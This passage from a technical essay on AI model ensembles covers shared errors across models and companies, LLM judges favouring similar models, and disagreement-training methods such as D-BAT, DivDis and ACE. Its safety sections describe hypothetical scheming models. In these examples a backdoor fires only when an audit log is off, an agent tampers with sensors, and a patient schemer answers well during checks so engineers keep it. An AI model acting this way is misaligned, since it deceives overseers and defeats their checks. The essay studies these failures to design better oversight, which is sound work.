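Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured how much different changes to the recipe help. They compared a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with dozens of others. Some differed only in their random starting weights. Others also had different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), a different architecture, a different training objective or different training data. For each pair, the researchers counted the images that exactly one of the two networks got right. If the networks' error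 rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$, this fraction is

$$e_A+e_B-2P(\text{both wrong}).$$

They mostly used networks with similar accuracy, between 74% and 78%, so a higher count means fewer shared errors. The count rose with each kind of change in the order just given, from new starting weights to new data.

The researchers also combined the internal features of ResNet-50 with those of a second network, selected the least redundant ones, and counted how many a simple classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. The classifier needed more features when the two networks had learned much the same things.

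| What differs in the second network | Features needed for 76% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 2,304 |
| Hyperparameters | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 1,392 |
| Training data | 512 |

ResNet-50's accuracy improved most when it was combined with ALIGN, which was trained on a very large collection of images to match them with text rather than sort them into labelled categories. ResNet-50 alone was right 76.5% of the time and ALIGN 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. Even a clearly worse network could help if its training was different enough. One version of CLIP, another model trained on images and text, scored only 63.3%, yet adding it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%.

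CLIP was better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better on nature. A different architecture also made networks specialise, but not in particular kinds of image. The researchers suspect that CLIP's strengths come from its data, which was collected separately and in a very different way. This is close to what Littlewood and Miller hoped for, with each method strong where the other is weak.

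It is hard to say how much of this comes from the data and how much from the objective. Only two networks were trained with a new objective on the same data, and the networks that differed most from ResNet-50 tended to have both a new objective and new data. Still, for anyone building an ensemble, the easiest change, a new seed, does the least to make errors independent, and the most useful changes require collecting another dataset or finding another way to train.

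### When language models from different companies are wrong

Language models from different companies differ in several of these ways at once, so their errors might overlap little. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers removes the agreement that comes from both models being accurate.

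On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from different companies still often made the same mistakes. On the first leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated agreement rose to about 74%, even for different companies. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company added about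 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure uses the probabilities that two models give to each option, not just the option each one picks. For every question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. They correct it for chance with the formula for Cohen's kappa, which was used earlier for the retrained Pythia models. The expected agreement is that of two independent models that have the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

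Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 0.8 to the correct answer on four-option questions. Their expected agreement is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or about 0.65, so an observed agreement of 0.8 would give a corrected score of about 0.42.

The models in both papers are much weaker than the best models of 2026. If the trend has continued, today's models share even more of their remaining mistakes, but establishing that would require a new measurement.

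### A model that checks another model

Shared errors matter most when one model has to catch another's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to hard questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's as correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

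A judge can overrate another model without favouring it, because it will mark a wrong answer correct if it believes that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company as the judge. They underrate more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question that it gets wrong itself.

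Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate how well job applicants fitted various jobs, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the last section's formula for the effective number of judges, 20 judges with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be a little too low, because a human who misjudged an applicant would make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

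They then simulated a job market in which each firm picks one of the models at random and interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms' choices were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 firms. With language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so these rejections may not all be shared errors. But if the models wrongly reject somebody, applying to more firms won't help much.

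### Where the shared mistakes come from

Two models can make the same mistake just because a question has a tempting wrong answer. Suppose that, of the models that miss a question, 75% choose the same wrong option and 15% and 10% choose the other two. Two of these models, picked independently, would agree $0.75^2+0.15^2+0.1^2$ of the time, or about 60%, which is the average on Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard. Similarly, separately written programs can share an error if their programmers each forget that three points in line can make an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees.

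Tempting wrong answers may also help explain why models share more of their mistakes as they become more capable. Better models no longer miss the easy questions, so the ones they still miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both give the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake, and this will happen more often with better models.

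But companies share a lot more than the questions. They all train on text from the public web, so a false claim that appears on thousands of pages will probably reach every model. Some developers also train on text written by other companies' models, which can pass on those models' mistakes along with their knowledge. The subliminal transfer described in the last section seems to need a shared starting model, but a student model can learn a false statement from text without one. Deals between companies can also make models more alike, if one company builds on another's model without saying so.

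Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test, too many for the agreement to be a coincidence. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. Somebody who put both in an ensemble because they came from different companies would, in effect, have been using the same model twice.

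### Do values converge as well?

Models from different companies may still have different goals. Factual questions have right answers, so models become more alike as they get better at finding them. Nothing comparable forces two capable models to have the same values. For instance, the reward models built on Gemma and Llama kept different preferences about love and freedom even when their developers trained them on the same data. Using both in an ensemble could help detect an odd preference produced by one company's pretraining.

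On the other hand, models can be alike even where there is no right answer. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's do. Companies also want their models to do similar things. If they all train on human ratings, and people tend to rate flattering answers higher, every company's model could learn to seek approval. A goal that came from one company's unusual data would be much less likely to be shared in this way.

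So an ensemble from several companies should protect better against some hidden goals than against others, but the figures for shared errors don't measure the difference. Measuring it would require putting the models in situations where a hidden goal would show itself and checking whether they do the same harmful thing. Kim and colleagues compared models from many companies on exam questions, but as far as I know, nobody has made a similar comparison for hidden goals.

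Average figures can also mislead because Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that inputs arrive at random. They more or less do for a radar, but a patient schemer waits for a real opportunity. Suppose one input in a million offers one, and each of five companies' models would take it with probability 0.9. Each model would look almost perfectly safe on average. If you assumed that the models failed independently across all inputs, you would conclude that all five would essentially never fail on the same input. But when the opportunity came, all five would take it with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%.

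## Can training force members to learn different goals?

Changing the seed, the data or the company makes ensemble members more likely to differ, but doesn't guarantee it. A more direct approach is to penalize members during training for giving the same answers as each other. The penalty applies only to separate, unlabelled inputs, because every member still has to get the labelled examples right. Nobody needs to know the right answers to the unlabelled inputs, since the members only have to answer them differently.

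Researchers developed this approach for classifiers that learn shortcuts, and most of the evidence comes from images.

### Pushing a second member towards shape

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a method called D-BAT, which trains the members one after another. The first learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. The second minimizes

$$\text{loss on labelled data}+\alpha\times\text{average of }G(x)\text{ over unlabelled inputs},$$

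where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a choice between the labels A and B,

$$G(x)=-\ln\bigl[p_1(A)\,p_2(B)+p_1(B)\,p_2(A)\bigr],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two members give to each label. The sum in brackets is the chance that they would give different labels if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. The penalty is therefore close to zero when they confidently disagree, and large when they confidently agree.

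In the example where the classifier sees only red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B, the first member learns the colour rule and gives an unlabelled red square a 0.99 probability of being A. If the second member also learns the colour rule, the sum is $2\times0.99\times0.01$, or about 0.02, and the penalty is 3.9. If it learns the shape rule instead, it gives the red square a 0.01 probability of being A, so the sum is 0.98 and the penalty is 0.02. Both rules fit the labelled data perfectly, so the penalty can lead the second member to learn the shape rule even though the colour rule is easier.

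Unlabelled red squares alone don't quite single out the shape rule, because the rule "only things that are both red and round are A" also disagrees with the colour rule on them. But that rule agrees with the colour rule on blue circles, so adding some unlabelled blue circles penalizes it and leaves the shape rule as the obvious choice. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for an idealized version of this example, that the second member ends up using shape and ignoring colour. The proof depends on having unlabelled inputs that combine the features in new ways.

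The two members now disagree on every red square, so a person can choose between them by labelling a few. If the person labels the squares B, they keep the member with the shape rule.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in training. When the colours were random, an ordinary network scored 12.3%, barely better than guessing, while the better of two D-BAT members scored 90.2%. D-BAT hardly helped on Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object and no planted shortcut. The better member scored 51.1% there, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary network.

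### Independent answers instead of opposite ones

At about the same time, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a similar method called DivDis. Its members share most of one network but have separate output layers, called heads, which train together. A training step takes roughly twice as much time and memory as an ordinary one. The heads minimize

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr).$$

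The first term is each head's loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between the heads' answers to unlabelled inputs, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's and is zero when they are statistically independent. The third discourages a head from giving every unlabelled input the same label, which would easily make its answers independent of the other heads'. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights.

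Lee and colleagues aimed for independence rather than disagreement because a head that reverses another's answers disagrees with it on everything but can still rely on the same features. After training, a person labels the inputs on which the heads differ most, and the engineers keep the head that gets the most right. With two heads, 16 labels were usually enough, and in one test a single label was enough.

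The clearest result for DivDis used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, while the test included all four combinations of bird and background. On the hardest combination, an ensemble of two ordinary networks was right 34.8% of the time, and DivDis was right 82.4% of the time. Using labels to choose the better of two ordinary networks gave only 36.0%, presumably because both networks relied on the background.

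The two penalties suit different unlabelled data. If the unlabelled set has equal numbers of all four coloured figures, knowing the colour rule's answer doesn't help predict the shape rule's, so the mutual information is zero and DivDis favours the pair. If the set has only red squares and blue circles, the two rules always give opposite answers, so either answer can be predicted from the other. The mutual information is then one bit, the same as for two copies of the colour rule. D-BAT works well on red squares and blue circles, but if the unlabelled set also contains red circles, it penalizes the second member for calling them A, even though the labelled data require that answer.

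Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, using images that joined a picture of a digit to one of a vehicle. Each method did best on the mixture of unlabelled images that suited it and lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy on others. When nearly all the unlabelled images paired digits and vehicles as the training set did, the accuracy of both methods fell towards chance.

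A member can also satisfy D-BAT's penalty without learning anything about shape. If the unlabelled pictures come from a different camera than the training pictures, the member can apply the colour rule to the training pictures and reverse it for the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises when telling the two sets of data apart is easier than learning a new feature. Such a member is worse for safety than one that adds nothing, because the penalty has trained it to recognize training data and behave differently elsewhere.

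### Newer methods

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called ACE, which makes the members disagree only where they already disagree most. Engineers first set a lower limit on how often the competing rules differ in the unlabelled data. With 1,000 figures and a limit of 5%, ACE picks the 25 figures for which the members' answers are closest to "A for the first member, B for the second" and the 25 for which they are closest to the opposite. It trains the members to give those answers more confidently and doesn't push them to disagree on the other 950, so it needn't make a member call a red circle B. It repeats the selection as the members change.

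Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, varying how often the competing rules differed. ACE did best when its lower limit was no higher than the real rate but fairly close to it, and did poorly when the limit was too high. They suggest trying several limits and watching for when the loss gets worse, though they chose their threshold for "worse" partly using the test results.

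They also tried ACE on measurement tampering, using two small language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. In this problem, an AI agent has a task, such as keeping a diamond in a vault, and sensors report whether it succeeded. In trusted examples the sensors are always right, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report that the diamond is there" fit those examples equally well. In the other examples, the agent may have tampered with the sensors. The researchers trained two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples and disagree on some of the others, then tested whether one of the classifiers could tell real successes from faked ones.

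The best existing method, which looks for signs of tampering, scored 0.985 on the vault version of this problem and 0.961 on a version that used generated stories, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the vault version and beat the other existing methods on the story version, without using the separate sensor readings that the best method relies on. This is encouraging for detecting deception by another system, but the members were classifiers, and nobody tested whether they had goals of their own.

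Later work has found more uses for forced disagreement, but also more reasons to doubt how much it helps. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), several heads learn to label clear images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones, so that disagreement can signal an unfamiliar image. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ordinary ensembles with different random starts are surprisingly hard to beat. Models trained on only the difficult examples either reached the same solutions as these ensembles or learned misleading correlations. The paper also found that ensembles of small language models did better than larger models on unfamiliar data, but this gain in accuracy needn't involve any difference in goals.

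Researchers have tried other remedies for agents that learn wrong goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favours training environments where the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got. An agent that always runs right would have high regret on levels with the coin at the left, so it would see more of them. In simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were better at preventing wrong goals than choosing environments at random, though they didn't always find the policy that they should in theory. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), the agent in the coin game can ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. Both approaches use outside information about the intended goal, which a penalty on agreement doesn't provide.

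### Why training for the ensemble's accuracy doesn't work

If only the ensemble's answer matters, it seems simpler to get useful variety by training the members together to make their average as accurate as possible. Training would then reward members for offsetting each other's mistakes.

In practice, training ensemble members jointly does worse than training them separately, as Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. Five copies of an image classifier called ResNet-18 reached an ensemble accuracy of 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. Joint training also did worse with each of the seven other networks they tried on the same images, in one case by more than 13 percentage points.

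The reason is easiest to see with squared error. For $M$ members with predictions $f_j$, average $\bar f$ and correct answer $y$,

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_j(f_j-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_j(f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

The last term is the members' spread around their average, which Jeffares and colleagues call diversity. Joint training therefore rewards diversity as strongly as it penalizes the members' individual errors.

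Members' predictions can become more diverse without the members learning anything different. If two members both correctly value a house at £300,000, training could shift one to £350,000 and the other to £250,000 without changing their average. Each member would then be wrong by £50,000, but the joint loss would be the same. Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion", although it requires no intention.

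They also tried giving diversity an adjustable weight $\beta$, with 0 for separate training and 1 for joint training. Shifting two perfect predictions apart by $c$ in each direction then changes the loss by

$$c^2-\beta c^2=(1-\beta)c^2.$$

Below 1, the shift raises the loss, and at 1 it has no effect on it. Above 1, training can lower the loss without limit by pushing the members further apart.

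Several measurements support this explanation. On datasets where the networks predicted numbers, diversity rose sharply as $\beta$ approached 1, often exceeding the ensemble's error. Subtracting a constant from each member's predictions, chosen to keep their average the same, typically removed about half of the diversity in jointly trained ensembles. Dropping random members harmed these ensembles much more, because the remaining members no longer cancelled each other's errors. In separate tests on images, jointly trained ensembles had a larger drop in performance from training data to new data.

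This kind of diversity would be useless against a hidden goal. Two members could have the same goal and still look different because one adds a constant and the other subtracts it. A rule that lets any member block an action would also work badly, since no member would be reliable by itself. D-BAT, DivDis and ACE avoid this problem because each member has to fit the labelled data by itself, and they encourage disagreement only on other inputs.

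### Goals that the unlabelled inputs don't reveal

Lee and colleagues' theory treats two functions as the same if they give the same answers to all the unlabelled inputs. A penalty on those answers can't distinguish between the functions either.

In a payment system, for example, every member might approve transfers to a certain account, but only when the audit log is off. If the log is on in all the labelled and unlabelled examples, this goal has no effect on the training loss. The penalty could make the members disagree about refunds and travel expenses while they all keep the goal. Adding examples with the log off would help, but only if someone thought to add them. If the goal were triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 instead, nobody could make the examples, because nobody knows the factors.

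If the first member is a patient schemer, it will also answer the unlabelled inputs as a good model would, unless it detects an opportunity in them to act on its hidden goal. D-BAT then pushes the second member away from good answers. When a person labels some of the disputed inputs, the schemer gets them right, so the engineers keep it.

The coin game is a more favourable case, because engineers can easily make levels with the coin in other places. They could penalize a second agent for making the same moves in those levels as the one that runs right. But the penalty doesn't depend on where the coin is, so the second agent could avoid it by running left or standing still. If the engineers can also calculate the reward in the new levels, they can train on them directly, as Langosco and colleagues did. Disagreement training is more useful when unusual inputs are easy to collect but people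 can judge only a few of them.

Language models can differ in even more ways that don't matter. Two models could avoid a penalty on matching text by choosing different synonyms and still recommend the same harmful action. The penalty would have to compare their decisions instead of their wording. Making them write differently would also interfere with consensus sampling, which needs safe models' outputs to overlap.

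Adding members doesn't solve this. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for $n$ unlabelled inputs with yes-or-no answers, there is always a set of $2n-1$ members in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none does better than chance. For example, if the right answer to all four inputs is A, three members could answer AABB, ABAB and ABBA. Any two of them agree on exactly two inputs, and each is right on exactly two. Adding their opposites and BBBB makes seven members.

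Real members are less arbitrary than this, because the network still learns some rules more readily than others. Benoit and colleagues found that D-BAT and DivDis produced members that were diverse but still in line with the network's inductive bias. On the bird pictures, switching from the best architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and going from two members to five didn't make up the loss. So if training forces a member to learn a different rule, it will likely learn another one that is easy to learn under the same recipe. If the easiest goals to learn under that recipe are all harmful, the second member may just learn a different harmful one.

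### Choosing between the members

If the first member already has the intended goal, the penalty pushes the second towards something worse. And whenever two members disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. An ensemble trained this way therefore needs a way to choose between its members, or a rule for what to do when they disagree.

Labels work when people can judge the disputed cases. If two members always disagree, and each label is independently wrong one time in five, one label identifies the right member 80% of the time and a majority of 15 labels does so 99.6% of the time. But if people share a mistake, such as preferring flattery, more labels only make it more certain that they will keep the flattering member.

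People can sometimes choose between heads without labelling new inputs. Lee and colleagues used a method that highlights the parts of an image that a head relies on. In their test, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose correctly from a single training image. Doing this for goals would require a way to see which goal a network has, and anyone who had one could also use it to inspect an ordinary ensemble.

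The engineers could also keep all the members and use a consensus rule. Disagreement would then signal that the training data don't settle the answer. But members trained to differ on unfamiliar inputs will also disagree on many harmless ones, which a person will have to check. If 3% of a company's 10,000 daily payments are unfamiliar, and the members disagree on all of those, somebody has to check 300 payments a day. ACE could reduce this number by requiring disagreement on fewer inputs.

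The penalty may also make members less accurate. Daniels and colleagues tested D-BAT on a version of the bird pictures in which a few birds appeared against the wrong background. D-BAT averaged 60.2%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training, and its results varied widely between runs. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% for D-BAT and 86.0% for ordinary training on the bird pictures. The two groups used different set-ups, so both results may be correct, but the gap between them suggests that D-BAT needs careful tuning.

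### Which shared cause does each change remove?

Retraining with a new seed, changing the recipe and penalizing agreement each deal with a different reason why members might share a goal.

| What differs between members | Shared cause it can remove | What they still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Accidents of one fine-tuning run | The pretrained model and the recipe | Another fine-tuning run |
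| Pretraining seed | Accidents of one pretraining run | The recipe | Another full training run |
| Data | Errors and coincidences in one dataset | Architecture, objective, optimizer | Another full run and a separately collected dataset |
| Architecture | One design's preference for certain rules | Data and objective | Another full run and a second design |
| Objective | Behaviour that one scoring method rewards | Data, often architecture | Another full run and a second way to teach the same task |
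| Answers, through a penalty on agreement | Preference for the same rule on the chosen inputs | Labels, and goals those inputs don't reveal | Suitable unlabelled inputs, extra compute and a way to choose |

The compute listed in the table is for training members from scratch, except where the table mentions fine-tuning. Developers can also apply a new objective or a penalty during fine-tuning, which takes less compute, but the members then share a pretrained model. DivDis has a similar weakness because its heads share most of a network. If the shared layers have discarded the information about shape, no head can use it.

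New seeds are enough to make members learn different goals when a training recipe is almost equally likely to produce either of two goals. On the bird pictures, both networks in an ordinary pair did badly in the same place, and a penalty worked far better than new seeds.

Changing the data helps only if the new data separate features that always appeared together in the old data. If a dataset contains only red circles and blue squares, for example, the new data need red squares or blue circles to separate color from shape, and a random sample of the same dataset will contain neither. Giving each member a different random sample is easy, but Jeffares and colleagues note that it is ineffective for ensembles of neural networks.

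A penalty on agreement can't correct the labelled data either, because every member has to fit that data. If people's ratings reward flattery, D-BAT will produce several flattering members that differ in some other way. Replacing the ratings with a different objective, such as whether a program passes its tests, could remove that cause of flattery.

The effect of the unlabelled data also depends on the architecture. Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT to train two architectures on the same labelled images but with two different unlabelled sets. With one set, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet-18 only 56.7%, where chance was 50%. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 77.0%. The two architectures tended towards different rules at the start, so they needed different examples to move them to the right one. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each member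 its own architecture and pretraining as well as a penalty for agreeing. This would remove several shared causes, but the members would still have to fit the same labels.
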